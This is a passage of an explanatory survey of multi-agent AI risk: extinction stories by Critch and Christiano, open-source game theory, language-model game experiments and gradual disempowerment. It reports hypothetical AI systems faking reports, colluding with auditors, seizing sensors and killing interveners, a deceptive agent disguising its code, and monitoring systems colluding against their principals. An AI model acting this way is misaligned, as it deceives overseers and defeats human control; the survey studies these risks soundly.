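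Shulman did not give a percentage in reply. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also thought it quite possible that a machine rebellion would involve software from several companies or countries, but that reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk, however many companies were involved. That December, Christiano told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. This is compatible with Critch's odds, because Christiano was estimating the damage from one cause and Critch the probability of one course of events, and a production web run by misaligned machines would count towards both.

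### A war between well-meaning systems

One commenter offered Shulman a version of the flash war in which every AI system tries to do what its principals want. The principals hand over most military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are highly competent at them. The systems commit themselves to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They tell their principals and convince them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene.

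Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at predicting the danger. Bargaining between machines might still end in mutual destruction, but the systems should have given their principals accurate odds of that beforehand.

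The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see that the systems outperformed people in many other areas and assume they were equally good at war. Competition might discourage careful testing, and governments had trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might think the machines would fight it better.

The systems in this story are intent-aligned but still fail their principals, so intent alignment alone can't rule out extinction. Shulman's answer is about likelihood, and he assumes that a system capable enough to be given control of the weapons would also be good at forecasting conflict. Those are different skills that might not improve together. The commenter has to assume that the systems on both sides are badly wrong about the same danger and that nobody finds out in time.

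### Christiano's failure story

In April 2021, Christiano posted a story of his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's essay, which he considered similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it.

The story also begins with an economic boom. Machine learning runs factories, manages investments and designs weapons, and people soon can't understand the details. They judge the systems by results, such as the money in their accounts or the safety of their cities in war games. At first, some systems fail visibly. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it make everything look fine.

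People fix each problem by training the systems on better measures. They penalise fraud discovered later, add cameras and satellites, and audit the auditors. This works for a long time, and life improves. But the systems that maintain the sensors were also trained to make sure nobody reports trouble. Eventually, machines take over the sensors and data centres so that the reports stay perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

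Competition matters in this story as well. People could still shut down the new economy early on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. But when Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each was looking for plans that people would approve of afterwards, regardless of whether people really got what they wanted. He distinguished this from a story in which machines try to help people but their interactions interfere with those efforts.

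Christiano did not present the story as his main prediction. He thought that alignment was somewhat harder in it than he expected, that society was more competent, and that the result was worse. He listed several ways to vary it:

- The systems might learn a different goal and behave well only until they had enough power, in which case failure would usually come earlier.
- The change from a slightly strange world to one beyond human understanding might take anywhere from 3 to 30 years. The story assumes about 3, and a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.
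- Society might be less competent, with widespread fraud and a breakdown of the institutions that correct it.
- People might use AI to make much faster progress on alignment.

Critch had varied which agents did what to show that the ending stayed the same. Christiano varied how the machines learn and how much time people have, and several of his variations change how likely or severe the catastrophe is. The difference reflects their disagreement about causes.

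Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for his newsletter, thought that each depended on both a failure of intent alignment and a failure of coordination. Critch agreed with him that if people fixed either failure, or made it much less severe, the story would no longer be very plausible.

### Whether intent alignment has to fail

The production web as Critch wrote it seems to require failed intent alignment. The companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers trained for productive business practices, and in the end the companies destroy what their own shareholders need to survive. Critch said in the discussion that he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to call them misaligned.

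A Prisoner's Dilemma with many players gives a version with aligned machines. Suppose 100 companies are each run by a machine that does what is best for its principals, the company's owners. Each company can gain 1 for its owners through an activity that costs the owners of every company, including its own, 0.05. Each machine goes ahead, because its owners gain 0.95 on balance whatever the other companies do. When all 100 do so, each company's owners end up with 1 − 100 × 0.05 = −4, whereas they would have had 0 if every company had held back.

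Christiano and Shulman would expect the machines to predict this and the principals to negotiate. This version ends in extinction only if the principals fail to agree even though their advisers have told them they will die otherwise. Critch considered such failures likely enough to worry about, and called the production web a failure to bargain. But his essay contains no scene in which well-informed principals try and fail to agree. Such a scene would have answered his critics better than another change in the order of automation.

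His critics also rely on assumptions. Christiano's argument about savings depends on secure property and on machines that stay responsive to their owners while they grow. Shulman's argument depends on honest advisers who forecast well, leaders who listen to them, and power remaining in a few hands while those leaders negotiate. If power spread to thousands of firms, even perfect advice might not produce a bargain.

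Shulman also conceded much to Critch by naming competitive pressure as the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. This suggests that competition and misalignment multiply each other's effects. Suppose that half of all powerful systems had a fatal hidden fault, and that competition led people to deploy 20% of the faulty ones without finding it. Then 10% of all systems would be both faulty and in use. Halving either the share of systems that are faulty or the share of faulty systems that escape detection would reduce this to 5%, so the choice between them depends on which is easier.

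Critch thought that a new researcher could do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation than on alignment, since companies worth trillions of dollars would pay for alignment anyway. He stressed that he was not asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. Christiano objected that in Critch's own story the companies try and fail to make their systems do what they want. He also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that companies release a system when it becomes reliable enough, because the companies in the story adopt less reliable systems to gain an advantage. Critch answered that companies do wait for a certain level of reliability, but that by default they choose the level that keeps them competitive, which may be well below what humanity needs to survive.

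## 2022 to 2026: further results on programs that read each other's code

Critch returned to open-source games, now using programs as models of institutions. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. In their theory, each institution sees exactly how the other operates before deciding whether to cooperate.

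### Why the kinder design can do worse

The two main designs both search all proofs of up to *k* characters:

- **DUPOC** ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is FairBotₖ under another name.
- **CUPOD** ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect against it.

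CUPOD sounds more lenient because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but other programs can exploit it. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds a proof and defects.

When *k* is large, two copies of DUPOC cooperate, as Critch had already shown, but two copies of CUPOD defect. Most people guess wrongly because they expect the searches to fail, which would make two DUPOCs defect and two CUPODs cooperate. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of the DUPOC match, about 95% got it wrong.

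The bounded version of Löb's theorem explains the mistake. If there were a short proof that two copies of CUPOD defect, each copy would find it and defect. By the theorem, this implies that such a proof exists when *k* is large enough, so both copies defect. Two DUPOCs cooperate by the same reasoning. In each match, the programs find the proof they are searching for, so their default moves don't affect the outcome.

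If *k* is too small for the proof to fit, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. Letting two CUPODs search for longer proofs can therefore turn cooperation into defection.

Two further designs try to prove conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The table lists Critch and colleagues' results for large *k*.

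| Match | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| DUPOC against CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC against CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD against CUPOD | Both defect |
| CUPOD against DIMCID | Both defect |
| DIMCID against DIMCID | Both defect |
| DUPOC against CUPOD | Unresolved (they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates) |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Unresolved |
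| DUPOC against DIMCID | Unresolved |

In the unresolved matches, one program searches for a proof of cooperation and the other for a proof of defection, so it isn't obvious what outcome a proof would bring about. A symmetry argument doesn't settle the match between DUPOC and CUPOD. Swapping the letters C and D turns each program into the other, which suggests that their searches succeed or fail together. They can't both succeed, because DUPOC would then cooperate with a program that defects, so the argument concludes that both fail. However, the letters stay unswapped inside the proof checker that both programs use, so the argument is incomplete.

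Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this match in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by specifying the proof system exactly and then using what they call a transposition argument. They also wrote the theory in Lean 4, software that checks proofs mechanically, and applied related techniques to other questions from the 2022 paper.

### Advice for institutions

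Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider first replacing CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones. If two institutions cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, and each would defect once it could predict the other's defection, becoming more open could start a conflict.

They also imagine a "cooperative affidavit" for two DUPOC-like institutions. Inspectors from each institution study the other's policies, culture and staff, and confirm that it cooperates once it knows its partner will. Both sides then sign a document stating that they will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The members of each institution read it, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves. The document is not a contract and sets no penalties. The argument is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some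 circular arguments of this kind are valid.

The affidavit works only if an institution's policies determine what it does. Unlike a program, which always follows its code, a company can appoint new managers or break its own rules, and it may show inspectors only what it wants them to see. A DUPOC-like institution would also turn away a well-meaning partner that was too complicated to check. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it rewards partners for being easy to understand.

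They give another reason to take the theory seriously. To reach a Nash equilibrium in a single game, players need to know what the others will do, so they must already have some way to learn about each other. They could often use the same access to show each other a commitment like DUPOC's and do better than mutual defection.

### Payor's lemma

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, whose own proof needs a specially constructed sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a lemma that does the same job without one:

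If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

In words, suppose PA proves "if it is provable that the provability of *x* implies *x*, then *x*". Then it proves *x*. The proof has six lines, each of which PA proves:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). Anyone who has a proof of *x* can extend it with line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption.
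4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). PA has just proved line 4 and can verify that proof.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used the lemma to show how a group can cooperate. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □*x* → *x*, which means that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, the plain-language version of the proof, calls a group with this property "trustworthy". If every member follows the rule, a proof that the group is trustworthy makes them all cooperate. This is the assumption in line 3, so by the lemma they all cooperate.

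Critch estimated that this takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Each member could also look for a proof that everyone cooperates, but the argument would then involve what A thinks about what B thinks about C, and so on.

The lemma's advantage is that Payor's proof doesn't require PA to prove □*L* → □□*L*, as the proof of Löb's theorem does. The lemma doesn't let programs with unlimited proof searches cooperate with anyone new. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □*x* → *x* only when it also proves *x*, so a member that searches for a proof of □*x* → *x* makes the same decision as one that searches for a proof of *x*.

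Weaker assumptions could help with agents that have only probabilistic beliefs about each other. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) explains that Löb's theorem fails when probabilistic belief replaces proof. That November, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) presented a version of the lemma that holds in one probabilistic logic. The author later added that the post's framing was confused and should not be taken literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions. It is therefore doubtful whether the lemma gives uncertain agents a reliable way to cooperate.

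### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

Principals who build their systems separately may choose different designs. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that four of these designs cooperate with one another: DUPOC, CIMCIC, a slightly modified PrudentBot, and his own ε-grounded FairBot. The older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not cooperate with any of them.

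The ε-grounded FairBot uses simulation instead of proof. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates immediately, and then every earlier program in the chain copies that move. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten programs on average.

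This program is slightly exploitable. In Critch's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise gets 1. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 + 2ε, or 1.2 if ε is 0.1, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Nobody gains by exploiting the program as long as ε is at most ½.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC by the following argument. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then DUPOC cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies DUPOC's move. So if its cooperation is provable, it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable.

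PrudentBot normally cooperates only if its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε regardless of its opponent. Oesterheld therefore changed the condition so that the opponent must defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. For example, a PrudentBot with a θ of 0.9 cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot with an ε of 0.05.

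Oesterheld mostly set aside limits on proof length, so his result doesn't yet cover everything a real computer could run. One of the open problems in the 2022 paper on institutions was whether a version of PrudentBot with such a limit exists.

Researchers disagree about whether proof or simulation takes less computation. Oesterheld had argued for simulation because proof searches take a long time. Critch and colleagues replied that if both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch added that proofs about each other avoid the endless nesting that simulations lead to. He is right about programs whose designers know which proof will be needed, but a program that only has to run the other's code has a clear advantage against an unfamiliar opponent.

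### What simulation can achieve

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so the expected number of simulations keeps growing if ε is below ½. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but the result may not show whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

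Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by letting the programs share a sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It then finds the moves made in those rounds by running the programs with the beginning of the sequence removed. Nothing in a program's input shows whether it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game doesn't know which round will be the last. Since every program has access to the whole history, each can identify who defected first.

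With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any achievable set of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as every player gets more than their threat point. This result is almost as general as Tennenholtz's theorem but doesn't require the players to submit identical text. Storing results instead of repeating simulations keeps the programs' average running time manageable.

Without shared random numbers, some agreements fail. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects by trying to run off with extra gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, and each of the others detects this in its simulations with probability ¾. They both hire the lawyer only if both detect it. Their random numbers are independent, so this happens with probability 9/16. Otherwise,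 pirate 1 gets an average of ¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10 = 13. Pirate 1 therefore expects 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is more than 10. The others could punish by defecting instead, but pirate 1 would still expect about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers. Principals who have never met could use a public source of random numbers, but they would have to agree on which one before the game, so this approach also requires some prior coordination.

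### Language models as players

In practice, programs have found it hard to benefit from access to an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament where programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models make it possible to assess code by judgement instead of proof.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand such programs. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model overall, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs. Its accuracy was still 84.2% when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with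 meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on programs that made random moves.

In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent's instructions were either to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to mislead its opponent where that helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes their coin. After every ten-round match, the agents saw each other's code and rewrote their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment ten times.

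The self-interested and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In one run, a deceptive agent planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and it instructed the programmer to disguise this as a simple rule of going for the nearest coin. Transparent code can therefore still mislead a reader who judges it by appearance, though such a disguise would not affect a sound proof of what the code does.

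Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread in a population if the more successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, the self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results provide little evidence about cooperation in a single round, because a program that plays ten rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The agents appear to have learned this, since their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards.

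A smaller test is closer to the original theory. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and it wrote the two programs in each match independently. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After both had cooperated in a round, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The old copy-recognising program would probably have defected throughout, because the two texts differed. But the instructions also suggested reciprocity as a fallback, so similarity may not explain all of the cooperation.

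In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to its partner's. The players soon found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but the results remained unstable in a harder game in which two players must collect food together. The players' rewards never conflicted in these games, so the experiment tests coordination but not protection against exploitation.

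#### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, can either share 60 units equally or keep them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. In the first tournament, each of nine strategies played the dictator against all nine, including itself. The dictator shared in 55 of the 81 cases, or 68%.

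| Strategy | Rule | Shares given | Shares received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that share with everyone | 3 | 7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 |
| Selfish | Never share | 0 | 1 |

Glass assumes that extra units matter less to a player who already has many. Under this assumption, giving a share lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and receiving one raises the recipient's by 3.43, so one extra share received offsets the loss from giving five. Mirror had the highest score, about 59, compared with 48 for Generous and 40 for Selfish. Only Generous shared with Selfish.

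Mirror resembles FairBot, but its rule does not determine what two copies should do, so the decision to share came from the language model. Glass notes that such a judge can recognise the same strategy in different words but sometimes misreads a cooperative one. The judge carries out every document as written, so the tournament leaves out the risk that a player publishes one strategy and follows another.

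### Networks that can be read but not proved

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and access to a network's weights is much less useful than access to a short program. Lin and colleagues give two reasons. A large network has billions of weights, and a second network that took them all as input would have to be even larger. Also, reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour, so comparing two lists can fail in the same way as comparing two program texts.

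Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. DUPOC would therefore defect against such an opponent even if the network were certain to cooperate. Critch and Krueger saw the same difficulty for people, who can't prove that they will cooperate.

Critch and colleagues argued that their theorems might also apply to systems that don't reason by formal logic, if those systems can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they take. They expected systems with very general reasoning abilities to qualify. This is plausible, but it concerns the system doing the reading. DUPOC cooperates only if there is also a short proof about the system being read.

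A program does not need to be certain that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q*. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 0.95. Each copy still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating. A good record in tests is not a proof, because a network that cooperated in 305 of 306 trials might behave differently in an untested situation.

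There are three ways around the problem, each with a cost:

- **Comparing copies.** Two agents that run the same model can check that their weights are identical. They would also have to compare their instructions, which will usually differ if they serve different principals.
- **Simulation.** A program like the ε-grounded FairBot can run a network without understanding it. It needs the opponent's weights and instructions, and the network must not be able to tell the simulation from the real game.
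- **Delegation to a short program.** A network can write a short program and let it make the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. Others can then prove things about the program, but they need assurance that the network won't override it. This suits a choice between C and D better than a long negotiation.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. For example, an agent might know only that its opponent belongs to the same family of models. In their model, each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and made cooperation more common when successful programs spread through a population.

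Duclaux and colleagues regard this partly as a danger. Principals often use one AI system to check another and want it to report any misconduct. If each system has an incentive to report the other but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means collusion against their principals. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency as something a designer should control. Principals here would want to understand both systems as well as possible while limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

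## 2023 to 2026: loss of human control through competition and dispersed responsibility

In Critch's extinction stories of 2021, no single company, country or machine is at fault. Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) included this kind of harm in *TASRA*, which classifies the harms AI could do to a whole society by who is accountable for them. Russell had earlier modelled humanity and its machines as one person with one machine. He and Critch now called that view insufficient, because safety has to be analysed at many scales of organisation at once.

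### Harm for which nobody is accountable

Critch and Russell take their method from safety engineering, where engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and use a series of questions to divide it into cases that cover every possible failure. They point out that a complete scheme can still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They asked about accountability because the answers suggest where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

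| Type of risk | Who creates the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group | The production web |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expects no major impact | Artificial hate speech, written to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expects a major impact but no serious risk | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust each other |
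| 4. Wilful indifference | A group that expects harm but does not intend it | A company keeps a profitable product that creates problems for its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | A non-state group that intends harm | Terrorists build a harmful system |
| 6. State weaponisation | A state that intends harm | An army uses AI in war |

A regulator can start with the creators and what they knew for types 2 to 6, but not for type 1, because several creators with different aims may have no common intention. Critch and Russell's real-world example of type 1 is the 2010 flash crash, which wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage, but that may not always be possible.

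One of their stories shows how such harm can build up slowly. Scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from public data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Some of the rejected applicants can't find work and steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the algorithm's predictions about unemployed people more pessimistic.

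No one in this story controls the whole cycle, but an identifiable group of scientists built the algorithm. One could therefore also call the harm "bigger than expected", a type that Critch and Russell acknowledge the story illustrates. Responsibility can be dispersed among the users of a technology even when its creator is obvious.

They also retold the story of the production web, the network of automated companies that can operate without people. In this version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals they learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is more open than in the 2021 version. At best, people shut the web down and then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can act together.

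Critch and Russell again traced the outcome to competition. Once automated companies can supply each other, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

Critch and Russell concluded that algorithms need to be regulated like food and drugs. People can't detect a little lead in each meal, but it accumulates, so regulators test food before anyone can notice the harm. Because inspecting companies one at a time would not reveal harm that comes from their interactions, Critch and Russell also wanted an institution to monitor algorithms worldwide and assess whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them. The institution would need a new technical discipline that combines control theory, economics, law and political theory.

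*TASRA* has only a short paragraph on multi/multi delegation. It warns that systems serving different people may end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each undoing the others' work, and calls for a good formal theory of many systems that serve many principals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that *TASRA* also does not distinguish catastrophes by how many people help cause them, and does not explicitly consider the killing of all humans.

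### Critch's move into healthcare

By October 2024, Critch had co-founded a healthcare company. He explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which gave a much more pessimistic forecast than his earlier one. He saw a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any mental work that people can do, and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance that humanity would survive this stage but gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI and die out later, most likely in the 2040s. In 2021, he had put roughly the same two risks at at most 3% for the first and at least 10% for the second.

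These are personal estimates, but they explain his priorities. By his numbers, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving the first stage. If it does, the chance that it dies out in the second is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

Critch calls the second process industrial dehumanisation. In his account, the machine economy includes industries that can build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight, while the human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. He expects the machine economy to grow at the expense of the human economy until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills everyone.

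Critch's account had not explained why machines that did what their owners wanted would destroy what those owners needed to live, a question Christiano and others raised in 2021. His new answer is that some owners won't mind. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as a species that replaces humanity within our lifetimes. Some people may see AI as humanity's children or think that humanity deserves to disappear, while others may care more about a short-term goal than about what follows. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that 1% to 10% of AI developers were willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

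Intent alignment can't prevent this, because an intent-aligned machine also obeys a principal who is indifferent to human survival. Critch still valued work on obedience, which he thought would reduce much of the first danger.

This answer fills the gap, but it means that some people now foresee the outcome and carry on, which in *TASRA*'s terms is closer to wilful indifference than to diffusion of responsibility. It also raises the question of how a small minority could prevail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* argued that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter thought the hard part was agreeing that the danger is real and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. Critch expected the minority to gain power as the process went on, much as the efficient subculture does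 in his 2021 example of two cultures.

#### Why a health company might help

Critch wants to strengthen industries that need living customers. A health company has no market if people die out, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep them alive and well. He calls the goal "regulatory capture" by humanity, borrowing a term that usually describes an industry controlling its own regulators.

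He preferred healthcare to other human industries partly because a medical breakthrough in China or the United States would alarm the other country less than an advance in education or entertainment, which could be used for propaganda. Developers in medicine also have to work out how a machine should care for people while respecting their autonomy and consent. His company collects patients' records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

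One LessWrong commenter asked how people could keep this kind of influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that people have to retain some power, and that they still have it in healthcare as the final consumers. Another commenter argued that machines can multiply so easily that any industry specific to humans would soon be too small to matter.

The objection about size is hard to answer, because a health company needs patients who can pay. If machines do all the work and people have no other income, the industry loses its revenue and its influence over governments. Critch's plan therefore depends on people keeping a large enough share of the economy's income.

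### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when society no longer needs people's work. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, is one of its six authors. They argue that the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Machines that are cheaper and better than human workers would weaken both people's influence over these systems and the systems' need for people.

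Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century. The economy produces what people want largely because people earn money by working. If machines take over the work, wages fall and the economy produces what whoever has the money wants. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, which speeds up the shift to machine labour before the machines are ready. People might still get richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse case, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities.

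**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once machines can create and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now produce the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

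Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even harsh rulers a reason to look after them. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. To see the effect of AI, suppose a government cares only about revenue, and spending 3 on schools would raise people's output by 10%. If it collects 90 in tax from people, the schools bring in an extra 9 and are worth the cost. If machines provide most of the revenue and people only 5, the schools bring in an extra 0.5, so the government doesn't build them. Machines can also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

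Kulveit and colleagues write that the production web described in *TASRA* "matches ours". Their main addition is the link between the economy and everything that might restrain it. In Critch's 2021 stories, governments try to control the companies but fail because countries compete with each other, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* governments also lose their reasons to try.

Solving a problem in one area can make another more fragile. For example, a state could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

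The process doesn't require any machine to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even while each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given locally. They propose measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening democratic institutions and studying how to align whole societies, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

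#### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not benefit people the way new technology usually has, because it may compete with them at almost all mental work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest.

They also doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check, because their influence on each other can harm people as easily as help them. For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

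Christiano's 2021 calculation supports a more specific objection, that people who own shares in a growing economy could live well without working, and their share of its wealth would shrink only slowly if they saved most of their income. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return. If one family's wealth grows by 3% a year and everyone else's by 10%, after 30 years the family's wealth relative to everyone else's is about 14% of what it was. People could avoid this by buying shares in the fastest-growing companies, but only if they had something to invest and the law continued to protect their property.

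Shulman's objection about honest advisers also applies here. A machine that follows a narrow instruction while its principal slowly loses everything is not clearly intent-aligned, since the principal would want a warning. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a warning may not be enough, because people who resist the pressure to automate lose out to those who don't. But they also recommend better forecasting tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests. So they and Shulman, whom they thank for his comments, agree that good advice would help, but it remains unclear whether people could act on it together.

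*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because making advanced chips still requires a long supply chain with many human workers. A war, widespread unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could stop progress before machines could do without people. Disempowerment might then stall, though perhaps only after a great deal of harm.

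### Two reports on systems with many agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, studied smaller and more immediate failures. The 44 authors include Kulveit, as well as Michael Dennis, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who had all worked on programs that read each other's code. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
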